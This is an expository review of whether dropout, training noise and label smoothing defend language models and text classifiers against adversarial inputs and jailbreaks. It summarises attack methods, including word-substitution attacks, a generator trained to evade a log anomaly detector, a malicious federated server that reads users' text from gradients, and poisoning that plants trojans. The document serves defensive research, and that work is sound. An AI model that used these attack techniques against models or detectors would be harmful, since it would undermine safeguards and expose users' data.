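# Dropout and training noise as defences against adversarial inputs in language models

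## What dropout and training noise do, and why random noise differs from an attack

Dropout and noise injection both make neural network training deliberately random. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. Noise injection adds small random numbers to something the network reads or computes. Engineers adopted both to stop networks from memorising their training data, and both are easy to add to an existing training run. Researchers have also proposed them as a defence for language models, the systems behind chatbots, against inputs crafted to make them fail, reasoning that a network trained under disturbance should tolerate it. However, crafted disturbances are very different from random ones.

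### Where the noise goes, and when

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of numbers for each token, called its embedding. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vectors the layers compute are called activations, and the numbers that training adjusts are called weights.

Dropout usually acts on the activations. At each training step it sets each unit to zero with probability $p$, independently of the others, and divides the surviving units by $1-p$. With $p = 0.1$, a unit whose value is 0.9 becomes 1.0 nine times in ten and 0 one time in ten, so its average stays at 0.9. This rescaling lets engineers switch dropout off when the model goes into use, because later layers then receive inputs of the size they received on average in training. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) treats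 dropout as multiplication by a random factor, either 0 or $1/(1-p)$. That factor has variance $p/(1-p)$, so the added noise vector is about a third as long as the activation vector at $p = 0.1$ and equally long at $p = 0.5$.

Dropout is one form of noise injection, which can add noise to the tokens, embeddings, activations or weights. Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2016), in *Learning Robust Representations of Text*, used the first three on a small sentiment classifier. They trained it with dropout on its hidden layer. At test time they replaced words with a placeholder symbol, each with a probability of up to 0.3, and in separate runs they added Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to the embeddings. Weight noise changes the model's parameters and leaves the input alone. These choices are not interchangeable, because replacing a token swaps one vocabulary entry for another, while adding Gaussian noise to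 an embedding usually produces a point that no real token occupies.

When noise is added matters as much as where. Noise used only in training affects the weights, but an attacker who has the finished model can study a fixed function. Noise at inference, meaning while the model is answering, changes that function from one query to the next. *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* (2018) keeps dropout on at test time in image classifiers. On CIFAR, a collection of small photographs, this cut the success rate of a strong attack to 43.33%, against 77.78% for a rival defence called SAP on the same network. For language models, *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) explores adding noise to the prompt, embeddings or hidden states of a finished model. Neither result directly shows whether training with noise makes a model safer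 once the noise is removed.

### What an attack is, and how researchers score it

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has chosen to make a model fail. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the standard account for images. The attacker computes how the loss (the number that training reduces) changes with each pixel, then shifts every pixel by the same tiny amount in whichever direction raises the loss. A person may not notice the change, but the classifier gives a different answer, often with high confidence. A typing error or a grainy photograph can also make a model fail, but nobody chose it for that purpose.

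The adversarial input that matters most for chatbots is the jailbreak, a prompt that makes a model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse, such as one for instructions on building a weapon. It may be a string of odd-looking tokens found by computer search, or fluent prose that places the request inside a story.

Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that produce the harmful or wrong output. Counting successes is simple for an image classifier, but for a jailbreak a judge, often another language model, has to decide whether the answer was harmful. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, compared six judges with the majority vote of three expert annotators on 100 prompts and responses, and recorded how often each judge raised a false alarm or missed a real failure. Success rates scored by different judges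 may therefore not be comparable.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Many defences that appear strong against attacks written before they existed fail once the attacker accounts for them. Against noise at inference, for instance, an attacker can test each candidate prompt on many random draws of the noise and keep the one that works most often. The algorithm in *Defensive Dropout* picks the dropout rate for a given attacker strategy, but in real use the attacker normally chooses a strategy after the defence is fixed.

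### Why noise in training might help

The case for a benefit rests on a short calculation. Let $L(x)$ be the loss on an input $x$, and suppose that training adds Gaussian noise $\xi$ with mean zero and variance $s^2$ to each coordinate. For small noise,

$$L(x+\xi) \approx L(x) + g^\top \xi + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\xi^\top H\, \xi ,$$

where $g$ is the gradient (the slope of the loss in each direction) and $H$ is the Hessian, the table of its second derivatives. Now average over the noise. The term with $g$ vanishes, because the noise is positive as often as negative. The cross terms in $H$ vanish too, because different coordinates get independent noise. That leaves

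$$\mathbb{E}\,[L(x+\xi)] \approx L(x) + \frac{s^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

The trace, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, is the sum of the loss's curvature along every axis. So training with noise amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on curvature, which favours flatter functions.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, took this a step further. For a squared-error loss the trace splits in two. One part is the sum of the squared slopes of the network's outputs. The other multiplies the network's error by the second derivatives of those outputs, and it can be negative, which makes the raw penalty unsafe to minimise directly. Bishop showed that this awkward part averages out near the optimum, provided that the network is flexible enough to match the average target at each input. What survives is

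$$\frac{s^2}{2}\sum_{k,i}\left(\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2,$$

averaged over the data, with $y_k$ the network's outputs and $x_i$ its inputs. He derived a similar result for the cross-entropy loss with yes-or-no outputs, a relative of the loss that language models use, where each squared slope gets extra weight when the output is close to 0 or 1. This is the most direct reason to hope for a defence, since steep slopes are exactly what Goodfellow's attacker exploits. The equivalence holds only for small noise, however.

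Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) reached a similar conclusion by a different approach in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*. They found that a network trained on jittered inputs learns a smoothed version of the target function, and noted that training needs many more samples before the noise averages out.

Dropout has its own version of the argument. Wager and colleagues worked it out for generalized linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, where a weighted sum of the features sets the probability of a label. For logistic regression the approximate penalty is

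$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} q_i(1-q_i)\,x_{ij}^2\,\beta_j^2 ,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight on feature $j$, $x_{ij}$ is the value of that feature in example $i$, and $q_i$ is the predicted probability. An ordinary L2 penalty would charge every squared weight at one flat rate. Dropout adapts the rate to the data. It charges nothing for a weight on examples where the feature is absent, and little where the model is already confident.

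Dropout helps a model learn from rare but informative features. Wager and colleagues built a simulation with 50 useful features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless ones that were always active. On test examples containing a useful feature, accuracy was 0.73 with dropout and 0.66 with the flat penalty. Over all test examples, it was 0.55 and 0.53. The drawback for a defender is that the same formula lets a rare word keep a very large weight, and an attacker can insert rare words. Wager and colleagues did not test this inference from the algebra, but it does show that a model can generalise better without becoming more resistant to attack.

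The algebra also applies only to linear models. *On approximating dropout noise injection* (2019) examined later attempts to write dropout in general as a penalty added to the original loss, and concluded that they were ill-founded. The idea that dropout acts as an adaptive L2 penalty can therefore guide intuition about deep language models, but it is not a theorem about them.

Some researchers are optimistic for a different reason. A network with dropout left on at inference behaves like a set of slightly different networks, and disagreement among them can reveal an input that none of them handles reliably. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) reports that approximately averaging over these networks gives some gain in robustness. It explicitly does not claim that dropout alone is a convincing defence, and it attributes the weakness to dropout underestimating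 the network's uncertainty.

### Why random noise is a weak stand-in for an attack

Keep the model fixed and compare two disturbances of the same length $e$. To first order, a disturbance $\delta$ changes the loss by $g^\top\delta$. An attacker who knows $g$ points $\delta$ straight along it and raises the loss by

$$e\,\lVert g\rVert .$$

Random noise points anywhere. In $n$ dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, so the change in loss has mean zero and standard deviation

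$$\frac{e\,\lVert g\rVert}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

Half the time the noise actually lowers the loss.

For language models, $n$ is very large. A prompt of 100 tokens with embeddings of 4,096 numbers each, a common width among open models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, has $n = 409{,}600$ and $\sqrt{n} = 640$. The attack is therefore 640 times as strong as a typical random disturbance of equal length. For a random disturbance to have even 1% of the attack's effect, it would have to fall 6.4 standard deviations from the mean, which happens less than once in ten billion draws. A model can therefore train on noisy prompts for a very long time without the noise ever resembling an attack.

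The square-root scaling also holds outside the idealised case. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that to change a linear classifier's answer, random noise must, with high probability, be larger than the best attack by a factor of order $\sqrt{n}$. They extended the proof to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries curve only gently. For networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the factor is about 400. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, derived the same scaling for Gaussian and uniform noise.

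Fawzi and colleagues also covered an attacker who controls only part of the input. An attack optimised within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions is weaker than the full attack by a factor of $\sqrt{n/m}$, so an attacker who controls 1% of the dimensions is only ten times weaker. Their measurements on four image networks came within about 10% of this prediction on average. Jailbreakers often face a similar restriction, since many attacks append a short string to an otherwise fixed request. If the slope were spread evenly over the 100 tokens of the example, an attacker who controls 20 embeddings would still do about 286 times as much damage as random noise spread over the whole prompt.

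Goodfellow and colleagues tested training with random noise on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their untreated network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Training with random noise of the same maximum size per pixel as the attack gave error rates of 86.2% in one variant and 90.4% in another, so neither was a real improvement. Adversarial training, in which the network trains on the attacks, reduced the error to 17.9%. The noise gave almost no protection even though a digit image has only 784 pixels, which makes the square root only 28.

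### What the first-order argument leaves out

This comparison holds the model fixed, but training changes it. Noise training can shrink $g$, as Bishop's penalty suggests. If it halved the slope, the attacker's gain would also halve, even though the ratio between attack and noise would stay at 640. How far the slope falls in a large language model has to be measured experimentally.

Text is also discrete, so an attacker who can only type must choose from a finite list of tokens and cannot add an ideal vector to an embedding. Each token swap changes the embedding by a large amount, which makes a first-order estimate of its effect unreliable. Li and colleagues put off studying disturbances to the words themselves for this sort of reason, and worked with the hidden layer instead. But a jailbreaker, unlike an image attacker, faces no limit on the length of the disturbance and can rewrite the whole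 request as a play or a chemistry exam. So 640 is a fair measure of how poorly random noise samples the worst case, but not an estimate of how much better a real jailbreak performs than a garbled prompt.

### The link between noise errors and adversarial errors

The strongest reply to the pessimistic argument comes from image research. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that mistakes under random noise and mistakes under attack are two views of the same region of errors. For a linear classifier the region begins at a flat boundary. Noise with standard deviation $s$ per coordinate moves the input towards or away from that boundary by a random amount, also with standard deviation $s$, however many dimensions there are. The error rate $\mu$ under noise therefore fixes the distance $d$ to the nearest error:

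$$d = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With $s = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error lies at a distance of 0.23. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image, a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 away from the original. A classifier that copes with 99% of disturbances of size 5.54 can still have an error more than 20 times closer.

Real networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested the linear formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. For most test images, the distance to the nearest error their attack could find was close to the formula's prediction. A model that makes fewer errors under noise should therefore also have errors that are farther from the test images. Consistent with this, training on Gaussian noise moderately improved resistance to attack, though adversarial training improved it more.

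The formula explains the word "moderately." Cutting the noise error rate tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, increases the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.31. Large gains in safety require error rates very close to zero, which noise training does not achieve. One CIFAR-10 network trained at $s = 0.15$ correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

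This seems to conflict with the null result of Goodfellow and colleagues, though the setups differ. Their attack was large, at a quarter of the full pixel range. MNIST is also unusual in other ways. Ford and colleagues examined an adversarially trained MNIST network that resisted small attacks better but handled random noise worse. Both teams ranked noise well below adversarial training as a defence. For language models, the link is a hypothesis based on analogy with image models. Ford and colleagues assume that noise leaves the right answer unchanged, which is reasonable for a grainy photograph. But scrambling enough words in a harmful request changes the request itself, so a refusal is then weak evidence of robustness.

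### What a convincing test needs

A noise-trained model has often had extra training, which can change refusals on its own. The control therefore needs to be a model trained on the same data, for the same number of steps and with the same settings, but with the noise set to zero. When random noise is compared with adversarial training, it should be the same size as the adversarial perturbations, as it was in Goodfellow's experiment.

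It also helps to repeat the training run, because results vary with the random seed. Goodfellow and colleagues trained their final digit network with five seeds, and its error on clean images was 0.77% four times and 0.83% once. That 0.06-point spread is more than half of the 0.10-point improvement on clean test images that they had earlier reported from adversarial training. Jailbreak tests are noisier. With 100 harmful requests, a success rate of 20% has a standard error of about 4 points from the choice of requests alone, not counting any variation from retraining the model or changing the judge.

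Ford and colleagues re-examined several image defences that had seemed to work but were later found only to hide the gradient, which stalled the usual search for errors without removing them. None of these defences improved accuracy under plain Gaussian noise. Random noise is therefore a simple screening test, at least for images. A defence that is said to stop attacks but doesn't even help with noise deserves suspicion. A defence that passes must still be tested against an adaptive attack, meaning one by an attacker who knows about the defence.

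Finally, the model must still answer ordinary requests. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, which is why work on jailbreak detection, including *Re-Triggering Safeguards*, reports false alarms as well as detections. A defence can also do harm that nobody thought to test for. On CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast, Ford and colleagues' ordinary network was right 86% of the time, while the one trained on mild Gaussian noise was right 19% of the time.

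## Dropout and label smoothing in smaller text models

Most experiments that vary dropout and then test a text model on adversarial inputs date from before 2025. They used classifiers and detectors far smaller than a chatbot, which take little compute to retrain at several dropout rates. Moderate dropout made little difference to how well these models handled adversarial inputs. One experiment found a large effect, at a dropout rate so high that the model became noticeably worse at its task.

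### Dropout against random word masking

In 2016 Li and colleagues treated dropout as the method to beat. Their sentiment classifier was a convolutional network, which slides small filters over windows of three to five words. It condenses a sentence into a hidden vector $h$ of 384 numbers and predicts the label from that vector. Their alternative to dropout adds a term to the training loss $L$:

$$\mathcal{L} = L + \lambda \left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial h} \right\rVert_2 .$$

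The added term is the length of the loss's gradient with respect to $h$, weighted by $\lambda$. It penalises steep slopes directly, whereas Bishop's analysis showed that input noise does so indirectly. To first order, minimising the sum amounts to training against the strongest possible attack of length $\lambda$ on the hidden layer.

The test was much gentler than that reading suggests. Li and colleagues replaced randomly chosen words with a placeholder and measured accuracy on four datasets. They tried dropout rates of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and four values of $\lambda$. With 30% of words masked, accuracy in percent was:

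| Dataset | Neither method | Best dropout rate | Best slope penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 76.5 | 76.8 | 77.0 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 89.8 | 89.9 | 90.0 |
| Customer reviews | 77.9 | 79.3 | 79.6 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 77.8 | 78.2 | 78.8 |

Masking had lowered the plain network's accuracy by 3.3 to 6.3 points, and dropout recovered 0.1 to 1.4 of those points. The slope penalty did slightly better, and the two together did better still, reaching 77.3% on film reviews. These figures overstate the benefit of both methods because they come from the best of several settings, and most of the gaps are small enough that a different random seed might close them. Setting the penalty too high, at $\lambda = 1$, lowered accuracy on masked film reviews to 75.5%, below that of the plain network.

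Dropout improved generalisation more when the test data covered a different subject from the training data. A network trained on film reviews classified 67.5% of customer reviews correctly without dropout and 71.6% with a dropout rate of 0.3. The slope penalty reached 72.0%.

None of this measures resistance to an attacker. Randomly removing 30% of a review's words leaves the one word that decides its label in place 70% of the time, whereas an attacker would always target that word.

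### Dropout against chosen word substitutions

Pal and Tople (2020) ran an attack in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer* on classifiers built on GloVe, a public table of word vectors, followed by an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word. The attacker has the public table and can send a limited number of queries to the finished classifier.

The attacker first scores 1,000 words by which label they push the classifier towards, then trains a second model on those scores to predict the score of any other word. The attacker then rewrites a text by replacing words with near neighbours in the GloVe table that push the classifier towards a different label, changing at most a fifth of the text.

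Pal and Tople repeated the attack on classifiers trained with a dropout rate of 0.5, applied inside and after the LSTM. On film reviews, the attack success rate was 95% without dropout and 96.7% with it. On a fake-news task, it was 80% without dropout and 76.9% with it. Dropout made little difference on either task and gave no real protection.

They attribute the failure to the attack's use of words that really do predict the label in the data. "Wikileaks", for instance, was more common in the fake articles. Dropout discourages a network from memorising its training examples, but a classifier that generalises well will still rely on such words. Wager's algebra for linear models suggested the same, since dropout there lets a rare, informative word keep a large weight.

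A second attack in the same paper exploits a weakness that has little to do with overfitting. In the fake-news data, 72% of real articles reached the maximum length of 512, against 45% of fake ones, and a classifier built on BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, learned this difference. When Pal and Tople shortened real articles, accuracy on them fell from about 90% to 12%. They did not report a dropout test for this attack, but switching off random units seems unlikely to remove a pattern that runs through the whole training set.

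Some of the successful rewrites may not keep the original meaning. One changed "terrible plot" in a film review to "unspeakable assassination", which a reader would hardly accept as the same complaint. The success rates may therefore overstate how often a classifier fails on text that keeps its meaning. This affects classifiers with and without dropout alike, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

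Results from a single dropout rate of 0.5 do not show what a higher rate would do. Pal and Tople speculated that a higher rate might stop the classifier from relying on individual words but reduce its accuracy.

### A dropout sweep on computer logs

Heavier dropout did help in a computer security experiment. In *Adversarial Robustness for Machine Learning Cyber Defenses Using Log Data*, Steverson, Mullin and Ahiskali (2020) trained six detectors that differed only in their dropout rate, from 0% to 90%. The data were login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, each a line of nine fields such as the user, the computer and the type of login.

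The detector was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind chatbots. It predicted each word of a log line from the words before it and summed its prediction losses into an anomaly score, so unusual lines scored high. The attacker tried to produce fake lines with low scores. To do this, the attacker could get scores from a copy of the detector but could not inspect its internals. The attacker also had a small sample of logs from a different day, but Steverson and colleagues shuffled every column so that the attacker could learn little from it beyond format and vocabulary.

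The attack trains a second network, the generator $G_\theta$, by trial and error. At each step the generator produces a line $x_1, \dots, x_T$. For each position $t$ it then completes the first $t$ words in 50 different ways, and the average anomaly score of those completions is $Q_t$. The training procedure compares $Q_t$ with $\bar{Q}$, the average score of the generator's lines over the previous 500 steps. Leaving out a small constant that prevents a logarithm of zero, it updates the generator's weights $\theta$ by

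$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} (Q_t - \bar{Q})\, \nabla_\theta \log G_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If a word leads to lines that look more suspicious than usual, the update makes that word less likely in that place. If it leads to less suspicious lines, the word becomes more likely. Subtracting $\bar{Q}$ turned out to be essential, because without it the generator either failed to improve or oscillated.

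Steverson and colleagues trained a separate generator against each detector for 100,000 steps, so the attack is adaptive. It also needs many queries, about 40 million per detector if each field counts as one word.

They scored the outcome by AUC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake line gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen real one, so 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing. In a separate test without a generator, they measured how well each detector identified real intrusions that a security team had staged in the network.

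| Dropout rate | AUC on staged intrusions | AUC on fake lines after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.991 | 0.165 |
| 10% | 0.992 | 0.272 |
| 30% | 0.992 | 0.329 |
| 50% | 0.990 | 0.277 |
| 70% | 0.987 | 0.422 |
| 90% | 0.933 | 0.680 |

Before the attack, every detector separated fake from real lines almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99. Afterwards, five of the six did worse than guessing. The detector without dropout rated a fake line as more normal than a real one about five times in six. Only the detector with 90% dropout kept an AUC above 0.5, and it still rated a fake line as more normal than a real one about a third of the time.

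The last row also shows that dropout makes the detector less accurate at ranking intrusions above ordinary lines. With an AUC of 0.933, an average of 6.7% of ordinary lines score as more suspicious than a staged intrusion, compared with 0.9% without dropout. The network logged 4 to 8 million lines a day, so an analyst working down the list would meet roughly 270,000 to 540,000 ordinary lines before a typical intrusion, compared with 36,000 to 72,000 without dropout.

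The AUC after the attack rises with the dropout rate, except between 30% and 50%, where it falls by 0.05. Steverson and colleagues report one detector and one attack per rate, with no repeats, so this drop is the best available hint of how much the results vary by chance. The rise from 70% to 90% is five times as large, so it is less likely to be due to chance. They also recomputed the scores after removing duplicate fake lines and got nearly the same figures, including the drop. This rules out a generator repeating a single successful line as the explanation, but the check used the same trained networks, so it isn't a second run.

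They suggest that dropout makes a network behave like an ensemble, whose decision rule is harder to reverse-engineer, but they did not test this. At 90% dropout, the noise vector is three times as long as the activations, by the formula in Wager's paper, and the detector predicted log lines much less well, with a test loss of 3.206 against 1.898. These less accurate predictions may instead have given the generator less to learn from, in which case a longer attack might still succeed. Login records are also a much narrower kind of text than chat prompts, so the 90% figure does not show what rate a language model would need.

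### Label smoothing

Dropout is one of several general-purpose methods against overfitting, and another of them has a better-documented record against attacks on text. Label smoothing leaves the network and the text alone and softens the answer that the network trains towards. For a task with $K$ classes, it replaces the target $y_i$ for class $i$, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, with

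$$y_i^{\mathrm{LS}} = (1-\alpha)\,y_i + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

With two classes and $\alpha = 0.45$, label smoothing gives the correct class a target of 0.775 and the wrong one 0.225. This is equivalent to adding noise to the labels and averaging the loss over it. If training replaced each label, with probability $\alpha$, by a class drawn at random, the average loss would equal the loss on the smoothed target, because cross-entropy is linear in the target.

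Yang, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned BERT and two smaller related models with and without label smoothing, then attacked them by swapping words. TextFooler replaces the most important words with synonyms, and BAE uses another language model to generate replacements. Both attacks only query the target model, while SemAttack also uses its gradients. The figures below are attack success rates for BERT in percent, first without smoothing and then with $\alpha = 0.45$, measured only on texts that the model classified correctly before the attack.

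| Task | TextFooler | BAE | SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 96.4 → 88.9 | 57.1 → 53.4 | 86.4 → 54.1 |
| News topics (AG News) | 88.3 → 77.5 | 74.8 → 62.8 | 52.7 → 30.5 |
| Restaurant reviews (Yelp) | 99.3 → 92.9 | 55.4 → 45.1 | 93.6 → 36.2 |
| Sentence-pair inference (SNLI) | 96.5 → 96.2 | 75.0 → 74.8 | 99.1 → 91.9 |

Accuracy on unattacked text barely changed. Multiplying it by the share of failed attacks gives accuracy under attack, which rose from about 3% to still only 10% for SST-2 under TextFooler, and from about 6% to 62% for Yelp under SemAttack.

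The second gain may overstate how much smoothing protects the model. Smoothing helps most against attacks that use gradients, and Yang and colleagues found the same with another gradient-based attack, whose success rate on AG News fell from 98.6% to 68.9%. An attacker with access to gradients should do at least as well as one with access only to the model's outputs. Yet on the smoothed Yelp model, SemAttack, which uses gradients, succeeded 36% of the time, while TextFooler, which uses only outputs, succeeded 93% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two attacks allow different word swaps, but without smoothing their success rates were only about six points apart. Smoothing may have made the gradients less useful to the attack without removing most of the model's errors. Several image defences failed in this way in the work that Ford and colleagues re-examined. Yang and colleagues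 did not try an attack designed to overcome smoothing, which would settle the matter.

In a few cases, label smoothing made attacks more successful. For ALBERT, a compact version of BERT, it raised BAE's success rate on SST-2 from 60.2% to 65.0%. The gains in robustness were mostly smaller when the training and test datasets differed. Stronger smoothing added little on AG News, where $\alpha = 0.1$ already cut TextFooler's success rate to 78.4%, almost as low as $\alpha = 0.45$ did, and values above 0.45 brought no further improvement.

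Yang and colleagues also report that smoothed models are less confident when an attack succeeds. On SST-2 under TextFooler, average confidence on these errors fell from 78% to 64%. This drop alone does not show better calibration, because smoothing trains the model towards a confidence of 77.5% on every two-class example, whether or not it is under attack. Showing better calibration would also require comparing confidence on the answers that the model got right.

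### Dropout as a defence of training data

More recent studies vary the dropout rate in language models, but they concern privacy. Two of them use LoRA, which reduces the resources needed to fine-tune a large model by freezing its weights and training small added matrices.

*LoRA-Leak* (2025) tests membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given text was in the fine-tuning data. Without dropout, the best attack on fine-tuned Llama-2 reached an AUC between 0.72 and 0.78 on three datasets. Raising the dropout rate in the LoRA matrices to 0.95 lowered the AUC by up to 0.154. The model still performed about as well at this high rate because dropout applied only to the matrices that LoRA adds. A penalty on large weights, another standard remedy for overfitting, changed the AUC by less than 0.01.

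*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) considers a more aggressive attacker, a malicious server in federated learning. In federated learning, many users fine-tune a shared model on their own devices and send only the resulting gradients to a central server. Before sending out the model, the malicious server sets the position encodings and attention weights so that each user's words pass through the first layers unchanged. It also arranges the LoRA matrices so that a single word dominates each column's gradient, which lets it read the words from the gradients. Without dropout, the server recovered every token of 16-token texts from Yahoo Answers.

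Sami and colleagues then applied dropout to the attention scores, so that each link between two tokens disappears with probability $p$ during the training step. The server recovered less text as $p$ rose:

| Dataset | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.2$ | $p = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 94.46% | 82.68% | 59.35% |
| Yelp | 92.58% | 80.29% | 63.42% |
| DBpedia | 92.17% | 83.00% | 60.50% |
| TREC | 95.28% | 81.60% | 58.03% |
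| AG News | 94.46% | 83.83% | 58.63% |

The effect is consistent across five datasets, but it is not evidence about adversarial inputs. The attacker here controls the model and is trying to recover the text, whereas a jailbreaker writes the input to get a particular answer. The *MineGrad* attack happens during a training step, when dropout is on and directly interrupts the copying. The recovered share stays close to $1-p$, the share of attention links left in place. The network itself has not learned to resist the attack. A jailbreaker attacks the finished model, normally with dropout off.

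Label smoothing reduced the success of most word-swapping attacks in Yang and colleagues' experiments, but it did not stop *MineGrad* on 16-token texts. The server still recovered every token at each value of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.4, because smoothing only rescales the gradient slightly. A regulariser's effect on one kind of attack is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another.

### Dropout and jailbreaks

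A direct test would be to fine-tune a chat model at several dropout rates, keep everything else fixed, and measure how often jailbreaks succeed. A single arXiv query covering 2024 onward found no study that did this, with LoRA dropout or any other kind. The search was limited, so such a study may exist.

Anyone who runs the experiment will need to account for training length. *ALLoRA* (2024) found that high LoRA dropout rates gave the lowest accuracy after short fine-tuning and the highest after long fine-tuning. A comparison at one short training length could therefore make an undertrained model look robust, or fragile. Reporting each model's task performance alongside its jailbreak rate would help to distinguish the effects of undertraining from real differences in robustness.

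Some recent defences for language understanding tasks are quite different from dropout. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines three methods on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. The first refuses an input when the model's probabilities for its first output token are too spread out. The second trains the model to express uncertainty. The third removes the dominant direction from the model's internal vectors, on the theory that attacks exploit it. A small network uses 31 features of each input to select which method handles it. The paper's comparison includes FreeLB, a form of adversarial training, but not dropout or random noise.

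On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, word-level attacks succeeded 75.5% of the time against the undefended model and 13.2% against the combined defence. The third method alone reduced the rate to 33.2%. Much of the difference arises because the combined defence gave no answer for 81% of the attacked inputs.

The combination also declined to answer 14% of the unattacked FEVER questions, and its reported accuracy of 95.1% leaves those out. If they are included, it answered about 81.7% of the questions correctly, the same as the third method, which answers every question and scored 81.65%. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, the same calculation gives 68.5% for the combination and 79.3% for the third method. The gain in clean accuracy that Abouzaid and colleagues report therefore disappears on these two datasets once refusals count as failures to answer. A full comparison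 is impossible because the table of clean results lists the refusal rate as "TBC" for several of the single methods.

In the jailbreak tests, the combined defence let through 2.7% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench and 14.3% of 1,405 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet. NeMoGuard, a specialised detector whose training data included the internet collection, let through 3.6% of those prompts. Neither test includes ordinary requests, so the false-alarm rate is unknown for both. Abouzaid and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work, but they note that an attacker could target both the methods and the network that chooses between them.

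## Random noise compared with adversarial perturbations in training

Abouzaid and colleagues compared their defence with adversarial training but not with random noise, so their results don't show which of the two works better. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, trained the same models with either random or optimised perturbations of equal size. The optimised ones usually gave a better balance of robustness and ordinary performance, though on text the advantage was small and had exceptions. Later work used optimised perturbations to make open chat models much harder to jailbreak, but did not include random noise in its main comparisons.

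### Three training objectives

Adversarial training looks for the worst small change to each example and trains the model on that. Split a network with weights $\theta$ into two parts, where $f$ computes the activations up to some chosen layer and $g$ turns them into an answer. For examples $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i+\delta_i)),\,y_i\big).$$

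Researchers cannot solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so they approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Each PGD step moves $\delta_i$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then scales it back if it is longer than $\epsilon$. After several steps, training updates $\theta$ once with the perturbation in place. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass, so training with a ten-step search takes roughly ten times as much computation.

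Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the perturbation from the input to the activations:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Casper and colleagues suggest that a hidden layer represents concepts more compactly than raw text does, so a perturbation found there may set off a harmful behaviour even when nobody knows the prompt that would trigger it. They do not assume that a real attacker can reach the activations.

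Training under random latent perturbations (RLP) replaces the search with a random draw of the same length:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\delta_i}\Big[L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)\Big].$$

If everything else stays the same, a gap between LAT and RLP measures how much the search helps. Comparing them at equal perturbation length favours LAT, because random noise is much weaker than an optimised perturbation of the same length. Casper and colleagues ran each method at several sizes, so random noise could do better at a larger size. By the square-root rule, however, noise in thousands of dimensions would have to be dozens of times longer to do as much damage, which would push the activations far outside their normal range.

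### Casper's experiments on images and injury reports

In each experiment, Casper and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on poisoned data to plant trojans, hidden rules that make a trigger produce a response the poisoner chose. They then fine-tuned it on clean data under RLP, adversarial training or LAT. At several checkpoints they measured ordinary performance, resistance to kinds of attack that the training had not used, and how well the training had removed the trojans. Comparing single checkpoints would be misleading, since a method can gain robustness by losing accuracy, so they looked at the Pareto frontier, the set of checkpoints that no other checkpoint beats on both measures.

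On ImageNet photographs, every point on the frontiers came from LAT, both for the 18 unfamiliar attacks and for the planted trojans. Ordinary adversarial training made most checkpoints more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks than the network had been before. Training on optimised perturbations therefore does not always improve robustness to other attacks.

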